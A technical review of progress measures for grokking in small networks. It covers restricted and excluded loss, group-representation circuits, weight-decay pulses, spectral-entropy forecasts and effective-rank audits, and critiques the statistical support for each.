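A single frequency separates the answers poorly. At frequency k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network adds up waves at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the correct answer scores high on all of them.

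Nanda and colleagues found these waves with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The embedding made substantial use of only six of the 56 available frequencies, and later layers used five of those six. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each of these five key frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million logits (113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs).

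A good fit could still describe a by-product of the real computation, so ablations tested whether the network depended on the key frequencies. Deleting any one of them from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the hidden units' activity that carry the five waves to the output raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among 113 answers. Four more seeds gave the same pattern, although each used its own three or four frequencies.

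### Two ablations repeated through training

Both progress measures are computed by repeating these ablations at every checkpoint. For restricted loss, one writes the logits as a sum of waves in a and b, keeps only the constant and the 20 terms for the five key frequencies, and computes the loss from what remains. A low restricted loss means the circuit could do the task by itself.

Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after deleting the five key frequencies and keeping everything else. A memorised solution should be spread over many frequencies, so this deletion should hardly affect it. Once the network relies on the circuit for its training examples, the same deletion increases the loss substantially. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network moves from memorisation to the rotation circuit.

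During memorisation, excluded loss fell with training loss, while restricted loss stayed high. As the circuit formed, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. In the last phase, which Nanda and colleagues call cleanup, excluded loss levelled off, while restricted loss kept falling and test loss dropped with it. These results suggest that generalisation came late because the remains of the memorised solution, which the restricted loss calculation filters out, distorted the working circuit's answers to unseen sums until training removed them.

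Excluded loss also passed a known-groups test. It did not rise in a network that was trained without weight decay and never generalised. Nanda and colleagues show this for one seed.

The sum of the squared weights might work as well as restricted and excluded loss, and computing it requires no knowledge of the network's algorithm. It fell smoothly while the circuit formed, then steeply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues plotted it beside the two losses but did not test whether the losses predict the time of generalisation any better, so the losses' incremental validity is unknown.

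### Other groups and disputed algorithms

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining them and a way to undo each combination. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the method to other groups. Its main example is S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

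They proposed that a network assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. Such an assignment is called a representation. The network then scores each candidate answer c by

score(c) = trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the correct answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of the plane, with one representation for each frequency, so the earlier algorithm is a special case.

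Chughtai and colleagues' main S5 network used two representations. The "sign" representation records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, while the "standard" one uses 4 × 4 matrices. Deleting both from the logits raised the loss to 7.60, compared with 4.79 for guessing uniformly at random. To compute restricted loss, they kept only the 17 directions of hidden activity that hold the products of these matrices. The same three phases appeared but took longer: the circuit formed until epoch 87,000, and cleanup lasted until epoch 120,000.

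"A Toy Model of Universality" studies networks trained on seven groups, using two architectures and four seeds each. All the networks used a version of the same algorithm, but they differed in which representations of the group they learned, even when only the seed changed. A restricted loss designed for one run may therefore track the wrong representation in the next.

A network can also learn part of the algorithm without generalising. Chughtai and colleagues noticed that small networks consistently learned the sign representation early, including those that later failed to generalise. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) prove in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* that a network whose inputs carry only sign information can answer at most one pair in sixty correctly. A measure that responded to any representation from the algorithm would have given false alarms on the failed networks.

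The measure was also less complete for some groups than for others. On S5, the average restricted loss was lower than the ordinary test loss, as expected if the ablation removed only noise. For transformers trained on addition modulo 113, the restricted loss was about 0.02, compared with a test loss of 0.0000003. A loss of 0.02 is still far better than guessing, but the discarded parts clearly helped the model's predictions.

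Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) disputed the algorithm itself. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, they reverse-engineered networks trained on S5 and found circuits built from the group's subgroups instead. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tried to reconcile the two accounts and judged each by converting it into a proof that the network's accuracy exceeds some minimum. A more complete explanation should give a shorter proof or a higher minimum, and the paper's own explanation did better than both earlier ones. This test is stricter than ablation, which can support an explanation that is only partly right.

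Even for modular addition, networks do not always form the circuit that Nanda and colleagues found. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that similar networks often learn a different method, and that adjusting the width or the strength of attention can abruptly change which method a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), however, argues that both methods carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Whether a measure works on a new network may therefore depend on how much low-level detail its designers built into it.

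### A test on parity matching

*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) adapted both losses to a task where they gave almost no warning. In parity matching, the network receives two numbers i and j from 0 to 47 and must output whether both have the same parity. The correct answers form a checkerboard over the 48 × 48 grid of possible inputs.

Let L be the grid of the network's logits at some checkpoint, where a positive logit means "same parity". Lin and Wang measure how much of the checkerboard L contains:

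C = L − mean(L)

R[i, j] = (−1)^i (−1)^j / 48

a = sum over all i and j of C[i, j] × R[i, j]

P = a × R

restricted logits = mean(L) + P

excluded logits = L − P

R is the checkerboard, scaled so that its squared entries sum to one, and P is the part of the output that follows the rule. Suppose the grid were only 2 × 2, so that the divisor is 2 instead of 48. If the logits are 3 and −1 in the first row and 0 and 2 in the second, the mean is 1 and a is 3. The restricted logits are then 2.5 and −0.5 in the first row and −0.5 and 2.5 in the second. The original logit of 0 favors neither answer, but the restricted logits give the right answer for all four pairs.

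Lin and Wang computed restricted loss on test data and excluded loss on training data in four runs. Restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before ordinary test loss did. They evaluated the networks every 25 epochs at this stage, so the lead was only two measurements. Excluded loss kept falling and rose only around the time of generalisation.

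They also looked for the checkerboard inside the network by taking a Fourier transform of the activity in its fourth and last hidden layer. The checkerboard's share of the energy (the squared size of the waves) stayed near zero until generalisation was close. The distance of the weights from their starting point, a measure similar to the one Barak and colleagues proposed, levelled off early and gave no warning either.

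Restricted loss agreed with the hidden-layer measurement, so these results don't show that it was inaccurate. The simplest explanation is that the network had hardly begun to represent the rule. But the network must presumably work out whether each number is even or odd before it can compare them, and neither measure would detect that earlier step. Lin and Wang report the hidden energy only for the combined pattern. Measuring the two single-number patterns in earlier layers would help to show whether the network had made no progress or had made progress that these measures missed.

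### Weight-decay pulses

Lin and Wang propose a different kind of measurement, which examines how a network responds to a disturbance instead of reading a number from a checkpoint. They restart training from a saved state, change the weight decay slightly for 500 epochs, restore it and let training continue. The response is the shift in the time of generalisation:

ΔT = (epoch at which the disturbed run reaches a chosen test accuracy) − (epoch at which the original run reached it)

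They tried ten doses at each starting point, five increases and five decreases in weight decay of 0.05 to 0.25. The normal weight decay was 5.0, so the largest dose changed it by only 5%.

Early in the plateau, the responses followed no stable order, and a stronger dose might make generalisation earlier or later. In the run that Lin and Wang describe in most detail, a stable order emerged around epochs 5,000 to 5,500. From then on, larger increases in weight decay consistently led to earlier generalisation and larger decreases to later generalisation. Test accuracy was still at chance at that point and did not reach 90% until roughly 4,000 epochs later. The lead for restricted loss was only 50 epochs. It was measured to the first fall in test loss rather than to 90% accuracy, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

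The total size of the weights does not seem to explain the change. Averaged over 30 runs, it stayed within about 4% of its starting value throughout the plateau. Its changes from one stage to the next were almost uncorrelated with changes in how closely the responses followed the dose (median correlation −0.03). The original work on restricted loss lacks this kind of discriminant evidence.

A team could not act on the 4,000 epochs of lead time, however, because ΔT cannot be calculated until the disturbed run has generalised. To learn at epoch 5,500 that the responses are ordered, the team would have to train ten copies of the network for thousands more epochs, until they generalised. A single undisturbed copy, trained equally far ahead, would show when generalisation happens. The pulses are still useful for studying how training works.

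The method also takes a lot of compute. The detailed run alone required 3,310 disturbed copies, and the whole study required 239,260 across 70 runs on three tasks. A team could test fewer starting points, but each copy would still have to train until it generalised.

The selection of runs limits what the parity results show. Lin and Wang trained 1,000 networks on parity matching, of which 177 reached 95% test accuracy by the end. They then required a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs followed by a fairly sharp rise, which left 105, and analysed the first 30. The four runs used to test restricted loss also had this pattern. These criteria are reasonable for studying a long plateau, but they select for runs in which a long lead is possible. The 823 networks that did not generalise could have shown how often an ordered response is a false alarm, but ΔT is undefined for a network that never generalises.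 The best evidence that selection did not create the effect comes from a version of modular addition without screening, where all 16 seeds showed the same change from disorder to order.

### Having to know the circuit first

In psychometrics, a test has content validity when its contents represent what it is meant to measure, as a driving test does by having people drive. Restricted loss on modular addition has strong content validity because computing it means running the proposed circuit without the rest of the network, which makes its values easy to interpret. If restricted loss and test accuracy are both low, memorised answers are probably overriding a working circuit. A fall in effective rank has no such specific meaning. But even a measure with strong content validity can give little warning if the mechanism it tracks forms late.

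Content validity also depends on knowing what to look for. Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished network. At epoch 2,000, nobody would have known which of the 56 frequencies to keep, and there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five. They mention that one could instead compute excluded loss separately for each frequency and take the largest value, and they report that the curves look broadly similar. An observer would still have to know that the network will use waves to add.

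Gu and colleagues consider Fourier-based measures too complex to be practical and instead propose the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers. This measure doesn't require frequencies, but it changes almost in step with test loss, so it gives little or no advance warning. It can also change independently of the property it is supposed to track. When Gu and colleagues added more layers to the network, the distance kept shrinking while test accuracy swung up and down.

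For tasks based on groups, Jeong and colleagues do not need a finished network. They use only the table of correct answers to calculate which small set of directions the embeddings should end up in. On S5 this set occupies 16 of 120 dimensions, so a random starting network has about 13% of its embedding there. By the end of ordinary training, the median share was 90.5%. When they confined the network to these directions from the start, the median time to generalise fell from 64,050 steps to 150. Pushing the embeddings towards the predicted directions during training also made the network generalise earlier, while an equally large push in random directions had little effect. On S5 the theory leaves two equally good candidates for this set, and a monitoring team could easily track both.

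This works because the researchers had the complete table of correct answers. No such table exists for deception or for skill at cyberattacks, so a team would have to find the relevant circuit in an earlier or smaller model and look for it in the next one. Nanda and colleagues consider this fairly plausible, and point to research that used small models to understand how larger ones learn from examples in their prompts. But the next model could acquire the same ability through a different circuit, as sometimes happens with networks trained on modular addition. Restricted loss would then stay high while the dangerous ability developed.

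## Spectral entropy as a forecast of generalisation

Spectral entropy avoids the main difficulty with restricted loss, because researchers can compute it without knowing the circuit. Truong and colleagues make the most detailed case for using it as a forecast. They claim that a transformer generalises soon after the entropy of its activations falls past a critical value, and that how far the entropy is above that value roughly predicts how many training steps remain. Their data show entropy falling as small transformers approach generalisation. However, the threshold, the lead time and the forecast are all weaker than they appear from the headline numbers, and their experiment does not settle whether the fall in entropy drives generalisation.

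### Ten runs on modular addition

Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with ten seeds, using 20% of the 9,409 possible pairs. The network memorised its training pairs within about 500 steps. Test accuracy reached 99%, their criterion for generalisation, at step 14,360 on average.

During training they regularly fed a fixed probe set of 512 training examples through the network and recorded the 128 activations in the last layer before the output. They computed the normalised spectral entropy from the eigenvalues of these activations' covariance matrix. Entropy computed on test examples never differed by more than 0.015 from entropy computed on training examples, and at generalisation their correlation across runs was 0.998. This is good evidence that the measure is reliable, at least with respect to the choice of probe set.

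Entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at generalisation. With 128 directions available, these values correspond to effective ranks of about 44 and 19.

The paper draws four main conclusions from such measurements:

- entropy falls below a critical threshold of 0.609 before generalisation in every run;
- the fall comes 1,020 steps before generalisation on average;
- the distance from the threshold predicts the remaining training time far better than the size of the weights does;
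- falling entropy reflects the formation of the waves that the network uses to add.

### A threshold taken from the outcome

Truong and colleagues calculated the 0.609 threshold from the ten runs, as the average entropy at the step when each one generalised, rather than fixing it in advance. Individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some generalised with their entropy above 0.609. They describe entropy as falling steadily until generalisation, so those runs had not yet crossed the threshold, and the first conclusion cannot be right as stated.

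Five replication runs on the same task show this directly:

| Run | Step of generalisation | Entropy at that step | Already below 0.609? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,300 | 0.607 | Yes |
| 1 | 11,300 | 0.617 | No |
| 2 | 12,000 | 0.555 | Yes |
| 3 | 9,200 | 0.654 | No |
| 4 | 26,500 | 0.621 | No |

All ten original runs would have crossed a threshold of 0.66 in time. But a higher threshold may also flag more runs that are far from generalising. Because all ten runs generalised, they can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate.

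The threshold also varies between tasks. Average entropy at generalisation was 0.589 for modular multiplication and subtraction, and 0.655 for S5, the group of rearrangements of five objects. Truong and colleagues recommend re-estimating the threshold for each new task from three to five completed runs. That may be too few, because the spread between seeds on addition alone (0.070) was slightly wider than the spread between the task averages (0.066).

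The paper also suggests stopping training when entropy crosses the threshold, and estimates that this would save about 7% of the steps without any loss of accuracy. But if the crossing came 1,020 steps before generalisation, a run stopped then would not have generalised yet.

### How much warning the fall gives

Truong and colleagues measured the 1,020-step lead from the first point at which entropy had dropped by more than 0.05 over five evaluations (about 1,000 steps), rather than from the threshold. Entropy fell by about 0.012 per 1,000 steps on average, so this criterion detects a drop roughly four times as fast as average. On addition, the rapid drop came before generalisation in all ten runs. They point out that this result is still compatible with a true rate as low as 69%.

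On S5, the same criterion gave advance warning in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to short runs, which generalised by step 5,400 and left little time to detect a drop with a 1,000-step window. This is plausible, but it doesn't make the detector more useful, because a monitoring team most needs warning of fast transitions.

Measuring the lead up to 99% test accuracy also makes it look longer, because a team watching test accuracy would notice it climbing from near chance before it reached 99%. Without a comparison with a simple alarm, such as one set at 10% test accuracy, it is unclear how much of the 1,020-step lead is warning that test accuracy could not have provided.

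In any case, a change in a measure before generalisation is weak evidence that the measure can forecast it. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, trained 180 small transformers on nine tasks and measured how many hidden units had settled on the same component of the task's structure. All 179 runs that generalised had memorised their training sets first, and memorisation preceded generalisation by more steps on average than the measure did. Any number that changes while a network is fitting its training data will therefore change before grokking. In the runs on addition modulo 97, memorisation came almost 14,000 steps before generalisation, a far longer lead than entropy had.

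A useful warning also has to separate runs that will generalise soon from runs that will take much longer. Sivasankar's measure barely did this. Within a task, the order in which runs reached its threshold correlated at only 0.18 with the order in which they generalised.

Even a close fit between lead time and generalisation time can be misleading. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) studies a different signal, based on the shape of the loss around the current weights, and reports its lead (the generalisation time minus the warning time) in 11 runs. The lead follows a power law in the generalisation time with an R² of 0.990 (the share of variation that the fit explains). But in the slowest runs the warning came after 2.6% of the training time, so the lead was bound to almost equal the generalisation time.

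### Forecasting the remaining time

Truong and colleagues go beyond a yes-or-no alarm and fit a formula for the number of steps left, where h is the current entropy:

remaining steps ≈ 245,000 × (h − 0.609)^1.65

At an entropy of 0.78 the formula predicts about 13,300 remaining steps, and at 0.70 about 4,700. It explains 54% of the variation in remaining time. The paper estimates that 95% of individual forecasts will fall within 6,000 steps of the truth. That is a wide margin for a run of 14,360 steps, and the paper advises readers to treat the forecasts as probabilistic.

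Their best-looking figure is much smaller, an average error of 3.2% on runs left out of the fit, but they calculate it one step before generalisation. In an average run, 3.2% is about 460 steps, whereas forecasting "now" at that point would be off by one step. If "one step" means one evaluation, or 200 training steps, forecasting "now" would be off by only 1.4%.

This close to the event, the error mainly reflects how far a run's entropy at generalisation is from the average. For example, replication run 3 generalised at step 9,200 with an entropy of 0.654, at which point the formula would have predicted almost 1,500 more steps.

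The claimed advance warning of 12,370 steps is the average time between the first forecast within 20% of the true generalisation step and generalisation itself. Nobody watching a run could know which forecast was the first accurate one, and the definition doesn't require later forecasts to stay accurate. Forecasts made without looking at the network can also do well by this standard. For each of the five replication runs, the median generalisation step of the other four can serve as a forecast. It is available before training starts and is within 8% of the truth for three of the five runs.

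Truong and colleagues fitted the same type of curve to several predictors, using 1,436 evaluations from before generalisation, to show that entropy adds predictive value. A negative R² means a predictor did worse than always guessing the average.

| Predictor of remaining time | R² |
|---|---|
| Distance of entropy from the threshold | 0.507 |
| Entropy | 0.379 |
| Weight norm (overall size of the weights) | 0.074 |
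| Share of training examples still wrong | −0.074 |
| Speed of change in entropy | −0.119 |
| Speed of change in weight norm | −0.164 |

The comparison depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The first two predictors differ only by a constant, so they carry essentially the same information, yet their scores differ by 0.13. Weight norm correlates with remaining time at 0.43, so a straight line would have explained about 19% of the variation instead of 7%. Entropy still explains more, at 54%, but its lead is smaller than the table shows.

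The table omits an obvious competing predictor, the number of training steps already taken. Each step brings generalisation one step closer, so elapsed steps should predict the number remaining. In a rough check on the five replication runs, a straight line based on elapsed steps explains about 12% of the variation in remaining time, but 89% without run 4, which took more than twice as long as any other. Elapsed time could therefore be a much worse predictor than entropy or a much better one, depending on how much the runs differ. The table also omits test loss, and the share of training examples the model still gets wrong is a weak substitute because it is close to zero for almost the whole plateau.

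A month later, the same team built a forecast on weight norm, the predictor that had done so badly. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) found that the squared norm shrinks roughly exponentially between memorisation and generalisation. Their formula predicts the delay from the time this shrinkage should take, with an average error of 17.7% on 26 new runs. Part of this accuracy probably comes from the learning rate and weight decay, which varied between runs and both appear in the formula. The norm still clearly affects generalisation, because when the team froze it or switched off weight decay after memorisation, none of six runs generalised, while all three untreated runs did. In the earlier paper, the team instead described the norm as growing and then levelling off, and played down its role.

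In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) sets a stricter standard. A forecast should have a known lead time at a capped false-alarm rate, and researchers should test it on runs where the ability never appears and on new runs after fixing every threshold. One candidate Howe tried on grokking, a spectral measure that needed no labels, initially gave 34,200 steps of warning. But on new runs it signalled for networks that had learned the wrong structure. It had largely been detecting the experimenter's changes to training.

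Howe also shows that a measure can correlate highly with when models learn a skill and still give little warning. Across 30 small language models, an internal circuit measure and a simple rule based on training loss predicted equally well the order in which the models would learn to continue repeated sequences, both with correlations of 0.977. But the circuit measure gave a median warning of 975 steps, while the loss rule gave only 50.

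### Entropy and Fourier structure

A fall in entropy does not show what the remaining directions represent. To find out, Truong and colleagues defined a second measure, Fourier alignment, in three steps:

1. Take the ten directions along which the activations vary most.
2. Correlate the activity along each direction with 96 waves in the correct answer, a sine and a cosine at each of 48 frequencies, and keep the largest correlation, ignoring its sign.
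3. Average the ten results.

Alignment began at 0.115, about what would be expected by chance from the best of 96 correlations over 512 examples. It rose to about 0.62 by the time the model generalised. Entropy fell as alignment rose in all five replication runs, where the correlations between them averaged −0.82 and ranged from −0.86 to −0.76.

Truong and colleagues take this as evidence that entropy measures the formation of Fourier structure without anyone having to specify the waves. But both curves have a strong trend, which alone could produce a high correlation. The calculation of the combined p-value, below 10⁻¹⁶⁸, also treats neighbouring checkpoints as independent observations.

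Comparing separate runs avoids both problems but leaves only five observations. At the moment of generalisation, entropy and alignment correlate at −0.48 across the five runs. The sign is as expected, but with so few runs the true value could lie between about −0.96 and 0.70.

Measuring alignment still helps, because it indicates what kind of structure is forming. Ablations like those of Nanda and colleagues would be needed to show that the network uses this structure to produce its answers.

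### Trying to prevent the collapse

If falling entropy causes generalisation, then preventing the fall should delay or stop it. Truong and colleagues tried to do this by mixing activations. During training they replaced each example's activations z with a blend that contained 10% of the next example's activations z′:

mixed activations = 0.9z + 0.1z′

Half of the training loss came from the original activations and half from the mixed ones, with the original example's answer as the target in both cases. All ten treated runs generalised, on average 5,020 steps later than the untreated ones. A one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.044, but a two-sided test would give about 0.09.

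Mixing was supposed to prevent the collapse directly, but the mathematics shows that it can't. Suppose z and z′ come from independent examples and have the same covariance matrix Σ. The covariance of the blend is then

0.9² Σ + 0.1² Σ = 0.81Σ + 0.01Σ = 0.82Σ

Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, so normalised entropy doesn't change. For example, eigenvalues of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.574, 0.082, 0.082 and 0.082, and dividing these by their sum gives the original shares again. In a real batch the examples may be slightly correlated by chance, but with 512 of them in random order the effect is small.

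Average entropy stayed higher in the treated runs. By the calculation above, this must be because the network learned differently under the new loss. It had to give the right answer even when its activations contained traces of another example. That may have required larger differences between the scores of competing answers, or slowed the removal of the memorised solution. Either effect could delay both generalisation and the fall in entropy without one causing the other. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out side effects such as altered gradients, so they call their evidence "interventional" instead of "causal".

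They did check one alternative explanation, that mixing works by changing the size of the weights. In a further 30 runs, they kept the mixing but rescaled the weights to match the norm of the untreated runs. Of these, 28 generalised, on average 8,304 steps later than the untreated runs (p = 0.00005). This makes it unlikely that a change in norm caused the original delay, but it does not show that entropy did. No group had rescaled weights without mixing, so rescaling itself may have produced some of the longer delay.

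In *How to Tame Grokking*, Kazanskii (2026) acted on the spectrum more directly by adding a penalty to the training loss equal to the sum of all covariance eigenvalues beyond the largest few. On addition modulo 97, this cut the average time to generalise from 66,400 steps to 33,000 for transformers, and from 362,100 to 6,900 for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simpler networks without attention.

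These are large effects, but stronger compression did not produce faster generalisation. In the MLPs, allowing 64 directions worked best, while allowing eight or fewer made generalisation slower and less predictable. The penalty also depends on the size of the activations, so halving them all would cut the penalty to a quarter without changing how many directions the network uses. Kazanskii therefore shows that the penalty changes the timing of generalisation, but not that lower dimensionality is the reason.

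### Whether the collapse is necessary

Truong and colleagues conclude that entropy collapse is necessary but not sufficient for generalisation in their setting. Their mixing experiment makes the claim of necessity hard to defend. If mixing kept entropy above the threshold, as they say, then all ten treated runs generalised without the collapse, so it was not necessary. If entropy did eventually fall below the threshold in those runs, then mixing only postponed the collapse, and the experiment never tested whether a network can generalise without it. Deciding between these readings requires each treated run's entropy when it generalised, but the paper shows averages over runs.

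Some evidence supports the view that low entropy is necessary for generalisation. The two runs with mixing and rescaled weights that failed to generalise also failed to cross the threshold within 50,000 steps. But we would expect the same result if low entropy were merely a by-product of generalisation.

A better test would keep entropy high throughout training and see whether networks can still generalise. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) examines the same question for neural collapse, in which the activations for all examples with the same answer converge towards a single point. On modular arithmetic, this clustering began before generalisation, much as the fall in entropy does, but the paper shows that networks can generalise without it. Neural collapse differs from low spectral entropy, so the result does not transfer directly, but it shows that a change can reliably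 precede generalisation without being necessary for it.

### An MLP whose entropy fell without generalisation

Truong and colleagues themselves provide the clearest evidence against reading low entropy as a sign of generalisation. They trained an MLP and a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 41, and both memorised the training set within 500 steps. The transformer's entropy crossed the threshold, and the network generalised at about step 1,600. The MLP's entropy fell much further, from 0.76 to 0.15, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps.

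An alarm based on entropy would have falsely predicted generalisation. The result also undermines the idea that entropy measures Fourier structure. No Fourier wave correlated with the MLP's main directions of activity at more than 0.052, so the activations had become concentrated in directions almost unrelated to the waves.

Truong and colleagues suggest that attention helps a network learn the right structure, an advantage MLPs lack, though they leave the cause open. Network type cannot be the whole explanation, because MLPs do generalise on modular addition under other settings. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, tuned the settings for each type of network and saw all five MLPs and all five transformers generalise on addition modulo 97, with similar average delays. Under a different learning rate, width and weight decay, none of five MLPs with the same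 depth and activation function generalised. The same team's later paper on weight norm and Truong's (2026) *At-Grok Is Not Converged* also include MLPs that generalised.

The MLP may also have needed more time. In Kazanskii's untreated MLPs, the effective number of directions in the deepest layer had halved by about step 15,000 to 25,000, but the networks generalised only between about steps 250,000 and 500,000. Stopped at step 80,000, they would have shown compressed activations and no generalisation. If the MLP on addition modulo 41 would also have generalised much later, its low entropy was a very early warning rather than a false alarm. It would still have been useless for predicting when the network would generalise, since crossing the threshold is supposed to mean that generalisation is close.

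Training on random labels removes this ambiguity, because such a network cannot generalise however long it trains. Mehendale and Chopra ran this control for the effective rank of weights, which fell by only 1.1% in five MLPs with random labels, compared with 10.5% in MLPs that generalised. The result was less clear in their transformers, where seven that memorised without generalising still lost 15% to 23% of the effective rank of one weight matrix. The entropy of activations needs the same control before anyone can estimate its false-alarm rate.

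Truong and colleagues nevertheless offer a rule for abandoning runs early. If entropy stays more than 0.05 above the threshold for over 30,000 steps, the network is unlikely to generalise. They report that this rule identified every failed configuration in their MLP experiments, but the MLP on addition modulo 41 failed with its entropy far below the threshold. Their diagnostic guide lists low entropy with low test accuracy as a sign that the architecture is unsuitable. A team can apply this advice only by measuring test accuracy, which the entropy diagnostic was supposed to make unnecessary.

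## Effective rank read at the moment of generalisation

Researchers use values read at the step of generalisation to set thresholds, as in the entropy study, and to describe what a network has learned. In a later paper, Truong, who also led the entropy study, kept training networks long after they had generalised and found that effective rank usually kept falling, often to a fraction of its earlier value. If networks trained with stronger weight decay had a lower effective rank when they generalised, for instance, that would therefore not be enough to show that stronger decay produces simpler circuits.

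### Similar readings, different endings

Truong trained MLPs on addition and multiplication modulo 59 and measured the effective rank of the embedding, computed from its squared singular values. This rank cannot exceed 59 because there are only 59 numbers to embed. The size of the weights affects when a network generalises, so Truong rescaled them throughout training to hold their total size at a chosen multiple of the size at which an unconstrained network generalises. Truong tested multiples from 1.00 to 1.40, training with six seeds at each multiple for up to 200,000 steps.

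On addition, networks held at 1.00 had an effective rank of about 46 when test accuracy reached 90%, and networks held at 1.05 had about 48. By the end of training, effective rank had fallen only to 42 at 1.00, but to 12 at 1.05. Anyone who stopped at generalisation would have thought the two settings produced about equally complex embeddings.

Truong reports that the value at generalisation was 3 to 5 times too high in the settings that compressed, with a median of 3.3, though some of the paper's rounded examples lie outside this range, such as falls from 50 to 7 and from 10 to 4. Truong also writes that reading the rank early inverts the trend across settings. This is true of the two settings above but not of the whole range, where the early values fall with weight size almost as consistently as the final ones (rank correlations of about −0.97 and −1.0). A study that read the rank early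 would have put the settings in nearly the right order, but it would have overestimated how complex the final embeddings were and missed that one setting hardly compressed at all.

Fixing the weight size did not cause the effect. With ordinary weight decay, the median effective rank still fell after generalisation, from 37 to 18 on addition, from 35 to 18 on multiplication and from 23 to 3 on a parity task. Two other measures also fell, but they add little evidence because they are computed from the same spectrum.

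On a one-layer transformer, the overstatement was smaller, with medians of 1.3 to 1.5 times for the embedding and output weights. Only 30 of 39 transformer runs reached 90% test accuracy. The two ranges are also not strictly comparable, because the transformer figures use unsquared singular values. In a smaller experiment that used squared values for both types of network, the overstatement was about 1.5 times for each.

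Truong shows that researchers could reach a wrong conclusion this way but names no published study in which they did, so the paper leaves open how often this has happened.

### How long compression takes

Truong measures the delay by dating compression to the step at which effective rank has completed 90% of its fall from its value at generalisation to its final level. For networks whose effective rank fell from 48 to 12, the threshold is 15.6. The median delay was 18,000 steps on addition and 17,000 on multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to generalise. On the transformer it was about 27,000 steps.

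These figures depend on the 90% rule. If compression counts as complete after 80% of the fall, the delay on the MLPs shrinks to about 11,000 steps; if it counts as complete after 95%, the delay grows to about 25,000. It is safer to say that the median delay exceeded 10,000 steps under every rule Truong tried.

### The audit procedure

Truong turned these checks into a program that other researchers can run on their own training records. It asks whether generalisation and compression happen at different times, and whether a change in weight size shifts both times in the same direction. It works in five steps:

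1. **Separate the two times.** Record when test accuracy reaches 90% and, independently, when effective rank settles.
2. **Exclude boundary settings.** Set aside settings in which effective rank hardly fell after generalisation.
3. **Flag runs that end too early.** If training stopped before the rank settled, the delay is unknown.
4. **Check the final level.** Confirm that the rank has stopped falling before using its last values as the reference.
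5. **Decline a verdict when there are too few data.** This applies if fewer than two settings remain, or if the correlation across settings is undefined.

The second step removes the addition networks held at 1.00. This is reasonable when computing a delay, since networks that never compress have no compression time to measure. But Truong describes these networks as not having fully generalised, although their accuracy had levelled off at about 99%, and the program excludes them because their rank did not fall. The claim that fully generalising networks end with a low rank is therefore true partly by construction. The excluded networks suggest that an MLP can answer almost every sum correctly with an uncompressed embedding.

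Passing the fourth step doesn't guarantee that the rank has finished falling. Some MLPs with weak weight decay generalised at an effective rank of about 22 and stayed there for a while. Much later, their weights roughly doubled in size and the rank fell to about 4. A run that ended on the plateau would have passed the check with a final value of about 22. Truong acknowledges that the procedure detects one kind of unfinished change and does not show that a network has converged.

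The minimum of two settings in the last step is too low, because a rank correlation between two untied points is always +1 or −1. Even five settings can mislead. In Truong's data on addition, compression time correlated with weight size at 0.95 across five weight sizes, which suggested that weight size controlled compression time. With nine sizes, the correlation fell to 0.29.

Truong tested the program on nine artificial sets of curves, fixing the correct verdict and the reason for it in advance. In some, every run ends too early. In others, the rank rebounds after falling, compression comes before generalisation, or heavy noise hides the pattern. The tests exposed an error in one version, which reported that both times followed the same order even though the correlation behind that verdict was undefined. That version had passed a simpler test, which only checked the output for the expected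 words. The nine cases are good evidence that the program handles curves of known shape correctly, but testing the software cannot show whether effective rank measures the complexity of a circuit.

### A law that failed its own test

In the MLPs, larger weights always went with a lower final effective rank (rank correlation −1.0 on both tasks). Truong called this a depth law and pre-registered a test of whether it held more generally. It did not hold in the transformer, where the correlation was +0.14 for the embedding and +0.82 for the activations.

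The law also failed in MLPs trained with ordinary weight decay, where final rank and final weight size correlated at +0.4 instead of −1.0. Stronger decay went with a higher final rank, but that alone would be compatible with the law, since stronger decay usually leaves smaller weights. The earlier correlation of −1.0 came from nine settings with six seeds in each, all using one type of network and one unusual training procedure.

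### The effect of LayerNorm

How much compression remains after generalisation depends on the architecture. Truong compared an MLP, a transformer without LayerNorm and the same transformer with LayerNorm added. LayerNorm is a common component that rescales each list of activations to a standard mean and spread. For each network, Truong computed how much of the compression was complete at generalisation:

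share completed = (starting rank − rank at generalisation) / (starting rank − final rank)

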